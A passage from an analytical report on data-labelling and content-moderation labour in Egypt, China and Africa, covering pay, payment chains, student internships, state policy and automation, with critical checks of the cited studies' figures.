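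Women made up 24% of the Egyptian respondents, a smaller share than in Venezuela or Argentina but slightly more than the one in five that the ILO found across developing countries. Raymond and colleagues suggest that concerns about online safety, weak legal protection and cultural constraints keep Egyptian women off the platforms, but the survey did not test these explanations. The women surveyed worked about as many hours as the men and at similar times of day. They were twice as likely to have no other job (21% against 10%), and they looked for new tasks more often.

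### Low monthly earnings and few hours

Respondents worked an average of 12.3 hours a week on platforms and earned an average of 2,793 Egyptian pounds ($58.76) a month from them. Raymond and colleagues compare these earnings with a minimum wage of 7,000 pounds (about $147), but that wage is for a full-time job.

Raymond and colleagues calculate that Egyptian data workers earn an average of $1.22 an hour, slightly above the general Egyptian average of $1.01 that they cite. The minimum wage comes to about $0.85 an hour for a 40-hour week. At $1.22, a data worker with 40 hours of tasks every week would earn about $211 a month, more than the average Egyptian salary of $195. Few could find that much work, and an unreliable supply of tasks was one of the workers' main complaints.

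A small number of high earners raised the average well above what most people received. Of the 599 people who reported their earnings for the previous month, nearly half had made less than $30, while about 4% had made more than $300.

Earnings also varied a lot from month to month, though the report probably overstates how much. Raymond and colleagues measured volatility with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of a person's monthly earnings divided by their mean. They classed anything above 100% as extreme, and more workers fell into this category than any other. But they treated missing months as zero, so someone who earned $60 in each of the three months but reported only one would have a coefficient of at least 141%.

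### How Microsoft's tasks reach Egyptian workers

More respondents had worked on the Universal Human Relevance System (UHRS) than on any other platform. Microsoft owns UHRS and uses it to improve AI systems through small tasks such as classifying images, transcribing audio and judging search results. The survey probably overstates the platform's popularity, because almost half of the respondents came from Clickworker, one of the companies that give people access to UHRS.

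Workers can get access to Microsoft's UHRS only by registering with a vendor such as Clickworker, Appen or OneForma, which later pays them for the work. OneForma's *Internet Judging*, an advertisement for speakers of many languages, describes the client only as a "Global Leading AI developer". Workers who petitioned Microsoft in *Asking Microsoft for fair treatment of UHRS workers* stressed that they did its tasks but worked for it only through other companies.

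The vendors have little control over the work. CrowdGen's *Complete tasks in the UHRS platform*, which contains Appen's instructions to its workers, explains that Appen neither designs the tasks nor decides how many are available. UHRS displays the pay rate for each type of task and mixes in test questions that workers cannot distinguish from real ones. Workers who get too many test questions wrong can lose access to that type of task, sometimes permanently. A task's owner can also restrict it to workers in certain places or with a good record on other tasks.

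Each person may have only one UHRS account, so someone who already works through one vendor cannot open a second account through another. Workers must log in from their country of residence and may not use a virtual private network. An Egyptian who sees few tasks would therefore risk losing the account by appearing to be in Germany to get more.

### From UHRS to a post office card

One participant in the discussions about payments described how money earned on UHRS passed through Clickworker and PayPal before reaching a card in Egypt. The companies' help pages confirm most of this account. According to Clickworker, a week's UHRS earnings appear in the worker's balance early the following week but stay locked for 39 days. During this time UHRS can check the work and reject anything fraudulent, and Clickworker deducts the pay for rejected work. Clickworker pays workers from Wednesday to Friday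 each week.

PayPal lets users in Egypt withdraw money only to a Visa card issued in Egypt or to an American bank account. It transfers the balance automatically on the first day of each month. These rules give the following timetable for a task done on Monday, June 1, 2026.

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Clickworker adds the earnings to the balance | June 8 or 9 |
| The 39 days end | July 17 or 18 |
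| Clickworker starts its next weekly payments | July 22 |
| PayPal transfers the money to the card | August 1 |

The worker waits two months in total. Clickworker also publishes a simpler schedule in which it pays for UHRS work after five weeks. The money would then reach PayPal earlier in July, but the automatic transfer would still take place on August 1.

Workers can withdraw money from PayPal sooner if they pay a fee. In *Udemy fees*, a thread on PayPal's community forum, a user says that a manual withdrawal in Egypt costs $5 and the monthly transfer is free. If this is right, someone with $30 would lose a sixth of it by withdrawing early, so it would make sense for most workers to wait, as the participant did.

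Getting a suitable card can be difficult too. The same participant contacted several banks, which said they no longer dealt with PayPal, and eventually bought an Easy Pay card from the Egyptian post office. It cost 120 pounds, about $2.50, plus around 15 pounds every three months. Other freelancers have this problem as well. In *PayPal in Egypt* (2023), the Egyptian translator Dalia Nour recommended post office cards to colleagues for the same purpose.

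Small earnings can take even longer to arrive. Clickworker pays workers only once they have at least €10 for PayPal, or €20 or $20 for the payment company Payoneer. Raymond and colleagues report that many respondents had earned less than $10 in three months. Anyone who had earned this on Clickworker alone would not yet have received any of it. Clickworker also warns that it cannot pay workers who cannot use any of the payment methods available to them.

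In the survey, 120 people said they had used unofficial intermediaries in the United Arab Emirates to transfer their earnings to Egypt. Raymond and colleagues do not explain how these transfers worked or what they cost. If Clickworker paid the intermediary directly, the worker may have broken its rules, since its *Invoicing and Payment* pages forbid using anyone else's account. The worker would then find it hard to complain to Clickworker if the intermediary kept the money. Venezuelans also rely on intermediaries, but mainly to exchange digital dollars for local currency.

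Raymond and colleagues recommend better access to affordable local banking so that workers depend less on such intermediaries. They also criticise Egypt's 2025 labour law because it does not mention platform work or regulate how platforms pay. The law created a fund for workers in irregular employment, but it places no obligations on platforms and does not address Egyptians who work for foreign ones.

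### Complaints about nationality and bans

Egyptians in the discussions thought their nationality reduced both their pay and the number of tasks they saw. One said that tasks paying $20 in Egypt paid $450 abroad. Raymond and colleagues did not compare actual tasks, so the gap could partly reflect differences between the jobs. But the general complaint is plausible, because task owners on UHRS can exclude whole countries, and Fairwork reports that many workers on online platforms complain of discrimination based on where they live. Excluding Egyptians from well-paid tasks would lower their earnings even if everyone received the same rate for the same task.

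Another participant said that people had complained together about a pay cut and "took a ban", which the participant called a "regretful, painful incident". This single account does not include the platform's reasons. Raymond and colleagues add that collective action occasionally succeeds, but they give no example.

Workers also believed that platforms were making it harder for them to contact each other, so they organised elsewhere. One had started an international Facebook group for UHRS workers and now ran about 20 groups. Like the Venezuelans, these Egyptians had built their own network outside the platforms, though workers recruited for research through social media are probably more likely than others to belong to one.

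Some participants worried about how the work affected their professional identity. Platforms judged them by ratings and completed tasks, and some thought a degree could count against them. One engineer wondered whether to stop mentioning theirs.

### A doubtful comparison with 2018

Raymond and colleagues ask whether Egyptian data workers are better off today than those in the ILO's 2018 report. They compare the $1.22 an hour that Egyptians now earn with the earlier rate in developing countries, which they give as $4.43. They conclude that hourly rates "remain frozen", although a change from $4.43 to $1.22 would be a fall of 72%.

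The comparison is also wrong because the $4.43 is Berg and colleagues' average for all countries, including the United States, and counts only paid hours. Raymond and colleagues measured the time workers spent on platforms, which probably includes some unpaid searching, so an average that covers unpaid time is a better match.

| ILO average for 2017 | Dollars per hour | Egyptian average of $1.22 |
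|---|---|---|
| All workers, paid hours only | 4.43 | 72% lower |
| All workers, paid and unpaid hours | 3.31 | 63% lower |
| Clickworker, paid and unpaid hours | 3.19 | 62% lower |
| Microworkers, paid and unpaid hours | 2.15 | 43% lower |
| Africa, paid and unpaid hours | 1.33 | 8% lower |

The African average is the closest match by region and would suggest that pay has hardly changed, but it comes from at most 58 people, only four of whom were in Egypt. Berg and colleagues also excluded 48% of the Africans who took part, mostly for failing attention checks, compared with 18% of the North Americans. The averages for Clickworker and Microworkers, the two platforms Raymond and colleagues used, come from larger samples, but most of those workers lived in richer countries.

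These figures cannot show whether pay in Egypt has risen or fallen. To find out, researchers would need earlier data from a reasonable number of Egyptians and would have to adjust for prices. The Egyptian pound lost more than half its value against the dollar between the two surveys, so $1.22 was worth far more pounds in 2024 than in 2017, but each pound also bought much less. The data do indicate that Egyptians earn far less than the worldwide average on such platforms. Their average is also low compared with a later ILO finding that half of online workers earned less than $2 an hour (reported by the Thomson Reuters Foundation, 2021).

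### Cairo firms with clients in China and the Gulf

Egypt also has firms that employ data workers in offices. Tubaro and colleagues interviewed managers of three such firms in Cairo, fewer than planned because of pandemic restrictions. These small firms had clients in China and the Gulf. Like their counterparts in Madagascar, they grew out of an outsourcing industry that already ran call centres and other services for foreign companies. But Egyptian firms depend less on France than Malagasy ones do, because only about 3% of Egyptians speak French and Egypt has business ties with many countries in Europe and Asia.

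The owner of one firm said that staff in a suburban Cairo office checked the feeds of face recognition cameras in China. Tubaro and colleagues could not establish what this involved. They had only the owner's description, whereas in Madagascar they had also interviewed the people who watched the videos. The Cairo staff may have been doing verification, confirming matches that software had already made. If they were recognising the faces themselves while the client sold the system as automatic, the work would be impersonation, as with the anti-shoplifting cameras in French shops.

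Checking faces in China does not require Arabic. Clients in the Gulf may well want Arabic speakers, but the interviews do not show how much of their work depends on the language. It is also unclear how much of the platform workers' work does. Raymond and colleagues asked about language skills but did not publish the answers, so we do not know how often clients hire Egyptians because they speak Arabic and how often only because their labor is cheap.

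The firms and the platforms seem to attract different people. Both rely on educated workers, but some of the Cairo firms employed mostly young, unmarried women, who typically stayed two or three years before starting a family or moving away. On the platforms, three quarters of respondents were men. An office may suit some women better than working alone online, or the managers may prefer to hire women, but nobody has interviewed the women about this.

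Office staff probably have steadier work, since their firms have embedded ties with clients. Home workers may find no tasks on some days and may wait two months to be paid. But the managers had an interest in presenting their firms well. Tubaro and colleagues also do not report what the staff earned, so it is impossible to tell whether they made more than the $1.22 an hour that Egyptians averaged on platforms.

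## China: annotation centres run with local governments

Chinese technology companies usually send annotation from rich coastal cities to poorer places inland, where local governments provide free offices, subsidies and help with recruitment. Wu and colleagues call this inland-sourcing. It gave mothers in some poor counties office jobs that paid well by local standards, while some vocational students had to annotate to graduate. Chinese technology companies seldom send annotation abroad, though some Chinese companies buy data work from firms in Cairo. By 2026 AI was doing much of the simple labelling, and Chinese AI producers increasingly wanted professionals.

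### Fieldwork at eleven sites

Wu and colleagues spent 277 days at their eleven sites between July 2019 and January 2024, in stays of 8 to 70 days. They observed annotation work, training and meetings, and conducted 192 interviews. Of these, 102 were with annotators, team leaders and supervisors. The rest were with 35 managers and executives, 23 engineers, 18 people from government offices and national AI institutions, and 14 journalists, researchers and other observers. Wu and colleagues could ask engineers and officials, whom platform surveys do not reach, why they wanted a centre in a particular place. They gained access through people who already worked at the sites. Companies that admit researchers may treat their staff better than those that refuse.

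The paper compares China with the United States, but the fieldwork covers only China. For American companies, Wu and colleagues rely on published research, most of it about platforms and outsourcing firms in poorer countries. This research would probably not cover an annotation centre that an American company ran itself in a small town in Ohio. The findings about China are therefore much better supported than the contrast between the two countries.

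### How a data labelling base works

A data labelling base is an annotation centre that a technology company sets up with a local government, a school or another local body. It works only for that company and typically has 50 to 100 workers.

| Participant | What it contributes | What it gains |
|---|---|---|
| Technology company | Tasks and the software that distributes them | Cheap, stable labour and control over its data |
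| Local government | Free space, subsidies, managers and recruits | Jobs that keep residents from leaving |
| Vocational school, at some sites | Students on compulsory internships | Placements for its students and sometimes a share of their pay |

The best-described base is in Guizhou, a poor inland province. The authorities had moved several mountain villages into a new housing estate, where residents no longer had land to farm and young adults were leaving. In 2018 the estate's community secretary, a local official, began negotiating with a large technology company that the researchers call B-Tech. Sixth Tone's *Behind China’s AI Boom Are Computer Rooms Full of Rural Workers*, an essay by one of the fieldworkers, describes the agreement. The community offered three years of free space, then subsidies, and took care of utilities and the network. B-Tech promised to create jobs gradually.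 The community insisted that the company give priority to women who were middle-aged, had little education or had children to look after.

At such centres, the secretary often became the legal representative. He chose a manager, a young person who had done well at school, and recruited workers from the community. B-Tech's headquarters sent tasks to the centre through a central platform. By 2021 the company had six centres in three provinces and planned 17 more, so it could choose the most suitable one for each task. The centres had to compete for work, much as outsourcing firms do elsewhere.

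Managers knew when workers' children finished school and who had a sick relative at home. In busy periods they put people with fewer family duties in high-output teams and gave many mothers simpler tasks. Because part of the pay depended on output, this probably lowered the mothers' earnings. A project manager at one large company said the company had spent years trying to allocate work by algorithm, but that the system would have cost tens of millions of yuan and local managers did the job better.

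Orders came in waves, and workers tended to leave when there was no work. Local governments therefore paid them 50 yuan ($7) a day to attend training that consisted largely of labelling practice. Some workers could also get up to 500 yuan in poverty-relief subsidies. The public thus paid part of the cost of keeping workers available for a large technology company, whereas an annotation company in Madagascar with no orders has to pay idle staff or send them home.

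Wu and colleagues contradict themselves about who employs the workers. They write in one passage that the local organisation does, and in another that the technology company hires them directly. The secretary's role as legal representative suggests that the local organisation is the employer for at least some bases. Who the employer is would matter in a dispute over wages, since a village body has far less money than B-Tech.

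The bases and other annotation sites recruited many disabled people, as well as middle-aged women and student interns. Sixth Tone's *In Training Machines, China's Disabled Find New Hope, Old Woes* follows a disabled annotator, Guo Peng, who checked a laser-scanned street map for points that differed from their real positions. Such work can suit people who cannot stand or lift things all day, though it strains the eyes.

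### Confidentiality and surveillance

Using an annotation base often costs a company more than hiring an outsourcing firm, even with subsidies. Companies pay more mainly because the data they label can reveal what they plan to build next. An engineer told Wu and colleagues that large technology companies did not want to put such labelling work on an open platform.

The Guizhou base handled data that B-Tech classed as highly confidential. One of its projects, for the United Nations, involved identifying shelters in a refugee camp. The local government paid for a "confidentiality room" with surveillance equipment that let headquarters watch for suspicious behaviour, though a team leader spoke with pride of B-Tech's trust in its staff. Companies also saw remote villages as secure because people there had close family ties and few outside contacts.

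One company reported 97% to 98% accuracy at its bases, well above that of most of its outside contractors. Long-term relationships and frequent contact with the client may explain the difference, as they did for the French start-up that used the same Malagasy annotators for years. But the figure is self-reported, and the bases may have done different tasks from the contractors.

### Why the work stayed in China

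Inland-sourcing, like offshoring, lets a company look for lower wages away from its headquarters. But the work stays under Chinese law, the data stay in China, and the government has a direct interest in where the jobs go. Officials wanted to reduce unemployment and bring digital industries to inland provinces that had little export manufacturing.

Managers also spoke of a "double wall" of regulation, which keeps foreign data out and Chinese data in. Since August 15, 2023, China's interim rules on generative AI have required providers to write clear annotation guidelines, train annotators and keep labelled data traceable. Providers must also check their systems' inputs and outputs for legal and political problems, and one leading company hired more content moderators to do this. These rules give companies a reason to keep close control of annotation, but they cannot explain why B-Tech opened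 its first base five years before they took effect.

Language may be another reason that Chinese annotation work stays in China. French companies can hire French speakers in Madagascar, but no large low-income country outside China has a mainly Chinese-speaking population. Wu and colleagues think that security matters more, since many image tasks require no Chinese. The owner of a Cairo firm said that its staff checked faces from cameras in China, which supports their point about language but also suggests that some Chinese data goes abroad despite security concerns.

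Inland-sourcing only partly describes the bases. Of the five that Wu and colleagues visited, two were in Shanghai and one was in the coastal province of Guangdong. Some companies evidently wanted the control that a base offers even where labour cost more.

### Factories and brokers

Other annotation centres work for several clients at once. Wu and colleagues call the large ones data labelling factories. They typically have 500 to 1,000 workers and belong to independent companies. One in Guizhou used only vocational students. Another, in Chongqing, mostly hired recent graduates and worked for Tencent, ByteDance, Didi and Huawei. The city gave it four floors of a skyscraper for free, enough room to double its staff of just over 500.

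The Chongqing factory could take on difficult projects because it had many people to choose from. For mathematical tasks, it screened applicants by their marks in the national examination. At another site, workers trained for half a month to label three-dimensional laser scans and needed two or three months to become good at it. Few of them earned much during training, so a small firm would have struggled to keep them. When the Chongqing factory annotated data for language models, clients kept changing their requirements and sent batches back. The factory negotiated monthly salaries for this work because, under piece rates, it would have had to pay for the revisions itself.

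The smallest centres have about 20 people and often depend on venture capital. They develop annotation software and pass much of the manual work to subcontractors, and their clients agree not to ask who does it. Local middlemen, known as *chuan chuan*, then look for cheaper suppliers in small cities in provinces such as Henan and Hebei. These chains resemble the one that connected an American voice assistant to a worker in France, but stay within one country. They also undermine the traceability that the 2023 rules require.

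### Wages in large and small cities

Pay differs greatly within China. Sixth Tone's *Across China, an Unseen Rural Workforce Is Shaping the Future of AI* (October 2023) found that an annotator might earn about twice as much in Hangzhou, a rich eastern city, as in Qingjian, a poor county in Shaanxi province. *China's AI boom depends on an army of exploited student interns* (Zhou and Chen, 2023) found that vocational students were sometimes paid less than the minimum wage.

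| Workers | Monthly pay in yuan | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Early annotators, 2015–16 | Up to more than 10,000 | Wu and colleagues |
| Annotators in Hangzhou, 2023 | About 10,000 | Sixth Tone |
| Annotators in Qingjian, 2023 | 4,000–5,000 | Sixth Tone |
| Workers at labelling bases | 1,500 plus piece-rate bonuses | Wu and colleagues |
| Full-time staff of one subcontractor | 3,000 plus up to 1,000 in commission | Wu and colleagues |
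| Interns at the same subcontractor | 1,500 plus 500 in allowances | Wu and colleagues |
| An intern in Shandong, 2021 | Just over 1,000 | Zhou and Chen |

Wu and colleagues report that wages fell at every type of site over five years. Their most striking comparison is between more than 10,000 yuan in 2015 and 1,500 to 3,000 at a recent subcontractor. It exaggerates the decline, because the first figure is a manager's memory of the highest rates and the second leaves out commission and allowances. The Hangzhou figure shows that some annotators in big cities still earned around 10,000 yuan in 2023. Much of the fall in average pay may have come from moving the work to places with lower wages and hiring people who accept less.

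### The case for poverty reduction

In Qingjian County, labelling was one of the best-paid jobs available. The company Qingjian Aidou grew out of a project that the China Women's Development Foundation, the financial technology company Ant Group and Ant's charity foundation brought to the county in 2019. Its general manager, Yu Tao, had run agricultural projects for the county. He told Sixth Tone that almost all earlier attempts to reduce poverty through pig farming and fruit growing had failed. Annotation needed little investment because the county already had fast internet.

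He Jie, 35, joined the company in 2020 after being a stay-at-home mother. She has a disability in her right leg, so a desk job suited her. She earned between 4,000 and 5,000 yuan a month checking road images for a navigation service, while local government employees typically earned about 2,000. Her colleague Li Fang used her own wages to pay for her daughter's dance lessons, which her husband considered frivolous.

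The company offered flexible hours and help with childcare. About 70% of its employees were mothers born in the 1990s. Yang Jianghua, a sociologist whose team has studied digital employment in 19 counties, said that many of these women had grown up without their parents, who had left to work in cities. They now wanted to stay with their own children. For them, a job in Qingjian could be the better choice even though jobs in Hangzhou paid more.

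He Jie reviewed more than 20,000 images a day, and her project required 99% accuracy. In an eight-hour day, she had less than a second and a half for each image. If she worked 22 days a month, she earned about a hundredth of a yuan per image. Several of her colleagues had quit during training. Sixth Tone interviewed women who had stayed, so the interviews probably give a favourable impression of the job.

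### Students who had to annotate

Vocational students in China must complete an internship to graduate. Factories and call centres have long used these interns as cheap labour, and annotation companies began to do the same. Managers at annotation firms in three regions told Zhou and Chen that they hired interns because they could pay them less and did not have to make social security contributions.

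Lucy (a pseudonym) studied computer science at a vocational school in Shandong and hoped to become a programmer. In 2021 her school required the whole class to intern at an annotation centre. For four months she sorted audio files, tagged children in surveillance footage and distinguished trees from pedestrians. She earned about 80% of the local minimum wage. She stayed on as an employee for another year, then left for a marketing job because the pay was too low.

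The best-known allegation concerns Baidu, the Chinese search company. It set up an annotation centre with a vocational school in Jiuquan, in the poor province of Gansu, and received 30 million yuan ($4.1 million) from the city government. In 2022 a student intern wrote on the mayor's online message board that the school had forced more than 160 students to annotate data for Baidu or lose their degrees. Baidu told Zhou and Chen that it had not known about the situation. It said it prioritised labour rights and employees' dignity and encouraged its contractors to do the same.

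The accusation comes from a single post, and Baidu's reply neither confirms nor refutes it. But it fits with Lucy's account and with what schools and managers said about similar arrangements. Baidu's reply shows how a base can make it unclear who is responsible. Because the school controls the diploma, it can pressure students to produce labels for Baidu without any instruction from the company.

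Some schools also kept some of their students' pay. One manager said that 60% of his annotators were vocational students who worked six days a week for 3,000 to 4,000 yuan a month. Their schools kept 600 to 1,000 yuan, or a fifth to a quarter. A recruiter in Jiangsu province had seen schools take up to half. In Guizhou, the founder of the annotation company Mengdong also ran a vocational school. Its 1,461 students brought in more than 19 million yuan in 2021, about 13,000 yuan each. Hu Dingxiang, who taught there and worked for the company, said the students' teachers were also their managers. Mengdong said it paid students and let those from rural areas work off their school fees.

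These overlapping roles make it hard for students to complain. Jenny Chan, a sociologist who studied student interns in manufacturing, asked whether students could go to a teacher about problems at work if the same teacher had sent them there. She calls student interns "unfree labor". Bingqing Xia, who co-wrote the paper by Wu and colleagues, described a student who lived in a company dormitory and could not go home for six months.

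Some interns applied for annotation jobs voluntarily, to earn money or improve their CVs, although one who did so at the AI company iFlytek was disappointed to spend the summer labelling data. A school in Zhejiang ended its annotation internships in 2021 after students objected to the low pay and long hours.

In January 2022 the Ministry of Education required employers to pay interns at least the minimum wage. It also banned schools from taking commissions and from making students do simple, repetitive work. As written, the ban on repetitive work could rule out many annotation internships. Most of the cases for which Zhou and Chen give dates happened before these rules, but the Jiuquan complaint came later in 2022.

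Nobody knows how many students were involved. One business owner estimated that interns made up 20% to 30% of China's annotators, but estimates of the total number of annotators vary widely. Zhou and Chen put it in the hundreds of thousands, while an expert cited by Sixth Tone put it at nearly two million. These figures imply between tens of thousands and about 600,000 interns.

The argument that the centres reduce poverty and the evidence of coercion largely concern different people. The women in Qingjian had few good alternatives, but they could refuse the job or quit, and some did, whereas Lucy could not refuse without giving up her diploma. The benefits to mothers therefore don't justify making students do the same work, and the abuse of students is no reason to close a centre where adults want to work. But both arrangements depend on local officials who want companies to bring jobs,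 and a city that has given a company 30 million yuan to open a centre has little incentive to look closely at complaints about it.

### The national policy on data labelling

The central government turned these local projects into an industrial policy. *Implementation Opinions of the National Development and Reform Commission and Other Ministries* (2025), by China's economic planning agency and three other bodies, is dated December 26, 2024 and appeared in January 2025. It calls for the industry to grow by an average of more than 20% a year by 2027. If the government counts from 2024, the industry would have to reach at least 1.7 times its size in three years. The agencies also promise "a number of" data labelling bases but don't say how many.

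The government intends to create demand for data annotation as well as supply. Public bodies are to list data that need labelling, and annotation is to become a category of government procurement. Companies can get tax relief and use local vouchers for data, algorithms and computing power. Other measures include research on automated tools, national technical standards and certificates for annotators' skills. The policy also encourages Chinese firms to annotate data for foreign clients, which seems to conflict with the barrier that keeps foreign data out.

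The policy does not mention wages, working hours or student interns. The only rights it promises to protect in the industry are those of annotation companies. It calls for coordinated regional development but does not mention poverty. Its American translators point out that it describes a high-tech industry of highly educated people, unlike the poorly paid workers in most accounts of data labelling.

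The locations have also changed. The first seven pilot cities for annotation include Chengdu, Shenyang, Hefei and Changsha (Xinhua, *China builds around 120,000 high-quality datasets*, 2026). All four are provincial capitals with universities and large companies. In August 2026 the National Data Administration announced another 32 pilot cities, bringing the total to 39 (高, *我国将在32个城市部署第二批数据标注先行先试工作*, "China to launch a second batch of data labelling pilots in 32 cities", 2026). These 32 cities will work on data for manufacturing, healthcare, transport and robots (MLex, *China to expand data-labeling pilots to 32 more cities*, 2026).

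In June 2026, the government released a further plan, which deals with datasets for particular industries. People's Posts and Telecommunications News' *National Data Administration Launches Six Major Actions* (2026) lists "tackling annotation bottlenecks" as one of the plan's six parts. The draft of the plan, the National Data Administration's *Implementation Plan* (2026), responded to a shortage of data for AI that operates in the physical world. Xinhua reports that China had about 120,000 high-quality datasets by the end of June, and that their total volume had grown by more than 60% in three months. The growth in volume is weak evidence about jobs, because an hour of video takes up far more space than a legal answer that took an expert an afternoon to write.

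### Automation and the rural centres

The women in Qingjian noticed the effects of automation early. He Jie had once earned up to 8,500 yuan a month with overtime, but by October 2023 this had become rare. AI had taken over many simple tasks, and employees reported fewer orders and lower pay. The remaining tasks were harder. Some required knowledge of finance or medicine, so the company offered more training and raised its educational requirements. Yu Tao said some workers who had left school early quit because they could no longer do the job.

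At about the same time, a small annotation firm in Hangzhou was automating the labelling of road scenes. Its software marked pedestrians and barriers first, and people corrected only the unusual cases. China Daily (2025) later described a similar change across the industry. Five years earlier, companies had sent the labelling of cars and traffic lights to small cities and rural areas, but they now needed fewer people for such routine work and were hiring trainers with professional expertise.

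By August 2026 the county centres were struggling. *教會機器認識蘋果之後，縣城「寶媽」被 AI 拋棄* (2026) ("After teaching machines to recognise apples, county-town mothers are abandoned by AI"), published by the Chinese-language outlet Initium Media, describes a programme that had set up 17 digital employment centres in poor counties by the end of 2023. About 5,800 people, nearly 70% of them women, had worked there at some point. A photograph shows the "former" project office of another Aidou company, in Yonghe.

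The 5,800 jobs were never all filled at once. They average about 340 per centre, but Yang estimated that a small county could supply only around 200 suitable workers. Sixth Tone reported in 2023 that companies in the Aidou projects employed just over 900 people. Many workers had therefore probably left before automation became a serious threat, though the 5,800 and 900 figures may cover different centres. No one has published how many women later lost their jobs because of AI.

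Inland China has kept some of its data work. In Guizhou, 135 companies with more than 16,000 workers collect or label data, according to CCTV News' *视频丨给机器人当“启蒙老师” 数据标注产业正加快发展* (2026) ("Being a robot's first teacher: the data labelling industry speeds up"). Much of the new demand comes from robotics. In Huishui county, small cameras record factory workers' movements as they work. Elsewhere in the province, staff operate dozens of robots and label the resulting recordings. Zhou (2026), in *Sensors, head-mounted cameras, recordings*, reports that the industry is recruiting large numbers of people across China to collect such data.

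These jobs could replace some of those lost in image labelling, and many probably don't require a degree. But they depend on factories, warehouses or expensive robots, which a remote county may not have. A mother who could label pictures between school runs may not be able to work a shift at a robot centre several hours away.

### Professionals paid by the task

Alibaba and ByteDance now run platforms, named Siriser and Xpert, that pay professionals to train AI, according to Novaknown's *China's Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026), which cites an investigation by the news site Rest of World. The platforms recruit teachers, engineers, architects, writers and others whose professions are under economic pressure. Tasks include assessing a company's profitability, drafting legal advice and showing how to delegate a job to an AI agent. Each task pays 100 to 500 yuan and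 can take hours.

If a task takes four hours, this comes to 25 to 125 yuan an hour. He Jie's monthly pay of 4,000 to 5,000 yuan is about 23 to 28 yuan an hour for full-time work. At the low end, an architect or lawyer might therefore earn no more than a labeller in Qingjian did in 2023, with no promise of another task the next day. The platforms also keep broad rights to reuse the work commercially, so they can keep using an example without paying the professional again.

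The National Data Administration supports this change. According to Novaknown, it called in June 2026 for experts to do more of the annotation, including writing examples of how a model should respond. Professionals may have as little influence over their work as other annotators. ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, interviewed data workers who did not know whether people or AI agents assessed their submissions and who had very limited rights to appeal. All had received less work over time, and what remained was harder and took longer.

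Siriser and Xpert also weaken the contrast that Wu and colleagues draw between Chinese bases and the platforms and outsourcing firms that American companies use. The contrast was fair for the sites Wu's team visited up to January 2024, but professionals who take tasks one at a time from an online platform have more in common with Mercor's contractors than with the women at the Guizhou base. Bases made sense when companies needed dozens of people to label similar images for months, but they are less useful to a company that wants one answer from a tax lawyer and the next from a structural engineer.

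Chinese AI producers also buy such work from American companies. The six largest Chinese AI labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, according to a Forbes report cited in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* in November 2026. For comparison, one research agency valued China's entire data-labelling market at 5.08 billion yuan ($713 million) in 2022. This spending makes Wu and colleagues' claim that China and the United States largely rely on separate annotation systems much less convincing for the newest models. American vendors recruit specialists around the world, so some of the people doing this work for Chinese labs may live in neither country.

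## Africa: a map and surveys made with the workers

Much of the published evidence on data work in Africa comes from Kenya, where English is an official language. In *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*, Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues (2026) found firms that do such work in 43 of the continent's 55 countries. But nearly everyone who answered their questionnaire about working conditions lived in Kenya.

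Eight people wrote the study. Three work for PersonalData.IO, an organisation that helps people obtain the data companies hold about them, and five are officers of the African Content Moderators Union. The officers had moderated content or labelled data in Nairobi for Sama, an American outsourcing firm, or for Majorel, now part of the French company Teleperformance. The two groups met online every week from August 2024 to March 2025.

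### The map

Union members wrote down what they knew about the firms that had employed them and their colleagues, and the group added information from the firms' websites. The members' knowledge helped because these firms change names and often describe data work as call-centre services. Someone contracted as a "customer service representative" may also label data and moderate content.

The map includes countries with at least one outsourcing centre, according to *Data4Mods*, the project's web page. The page describes an earlier version with 78 centres in 39 countries. Nigeria had the most, with eight. One centre is a low threshold, and some centres may do very little data work because the firms also offer other services. The map shows where the firms have offices but doesn't show how many people label data there.

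Only ten of the 17 firms on the map have active operations in Africa. Some others, such as Toloka AI, have no local offices and hire Africans to work remotely. Six firms have their headquarters in Africa, five in North America and four in Europe.

Pidoux and colleagues conclude that the industry mainly serves North American and European clients, but they found client information for only seven firms. One of these, Realm Digital, works for Standard Bank and Vodacom, both South African. Better information is hard to get because contracts often limit what outsourcing firms can say, as Wangari and Vaidyanathan explain in *How Big Tech hides its outsourced African workforce*.

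The study's figures for company size are unreliable. It lists the firm Africashore as having 3,047,956 employees, which would make it the largest private employer in the world. The 410,000 listed for Teleperformance Nigeria is probably the group's worldwide headcount.

### The questionnaire

The union sent the questionnaire to its own network, and 81 people answered at least part of it. Of the 66 who gave their location, 62 were in Kenya, two in Uganda and two in Ethiopia. None of them were in Nigeria, although it had the most centres. All but three of the 81 were content moderators, and 67 were unemployed.

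Of the 68 people who named an employer, 48 had worked for Sama. The firm stopped doing content moderation in March 2023, more than a year before the project began, so many of the answers probably describe jobs that no longer existed.

Most contracts were for a year or less. Among the 63 people who answered the question about contract length, 22 had contracts of six to 12 months, 20 had shorter ones and seven had no contract. Sama accounted for 14 of the 15 contracts under three months. Working days were often longer than agreed. Of 61 people, 27 had contracts for more than eight hours a day, but 38 of 62 said they worked more than eight hours.

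The most common monthly pay was $251 to $500, which 34 of 58 people reported. Pidoux and colleagues write that 72% earned $500 or less, but that figure leaves out the five people who earned under $100, and the correct share is 81%. They compare these wages with a Kenyan average of $590.

Of 63 people asked about problems at work, 56 mentioned low pay, 54 high emotional stress, 52 fear of reprisals for speaking up, and 47 a lack of psychological support. The researchers had developed the questions from union members' experiences, so it isn't surprising that people in the union's network recognised the same problems.

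### More evidence from Kenya

Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026) surveyed 134 data workers in Kenya in December 2025 for *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*. Most labelled data, and half also moderated content.

| | Pidoux and colleagues | Wilson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 81 | 134 |
| Recruited through | The moderators' union | A data workers' collective |
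| Content moderators | 78 | 67 |
| Most common monthly pay | $251–500 | $200–300 |
| Working time | 38 of 62 worked over 8 hours a day | 65 of 134 worked 40–60 hours a week |

Both surveys report low pay, but they are not fully independent. Both recruited respondents through workers' organisations, and Mophat Okinyi, an officer of the moderators' union, is an author of both.

The second survey has better information on disturbing material. Sixty of the 134 respondents saw graphic content every day, and people who saw more of it did not earn more. Wilson and colleagues also report that 79 people said they had worked directly for a large technology company, 51 of them for OpenAI. Some of them may have been naming the client of a contractor that employed them. In the earlier survey, 11 of the 15 people who selected Meta as an employer also named an outsourcing firm. Rojas reports in *Gruelling,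 low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain* that OpenAI told the news agency AFP it has strict rules for subcontractors on pay and safety and acts when they break them.

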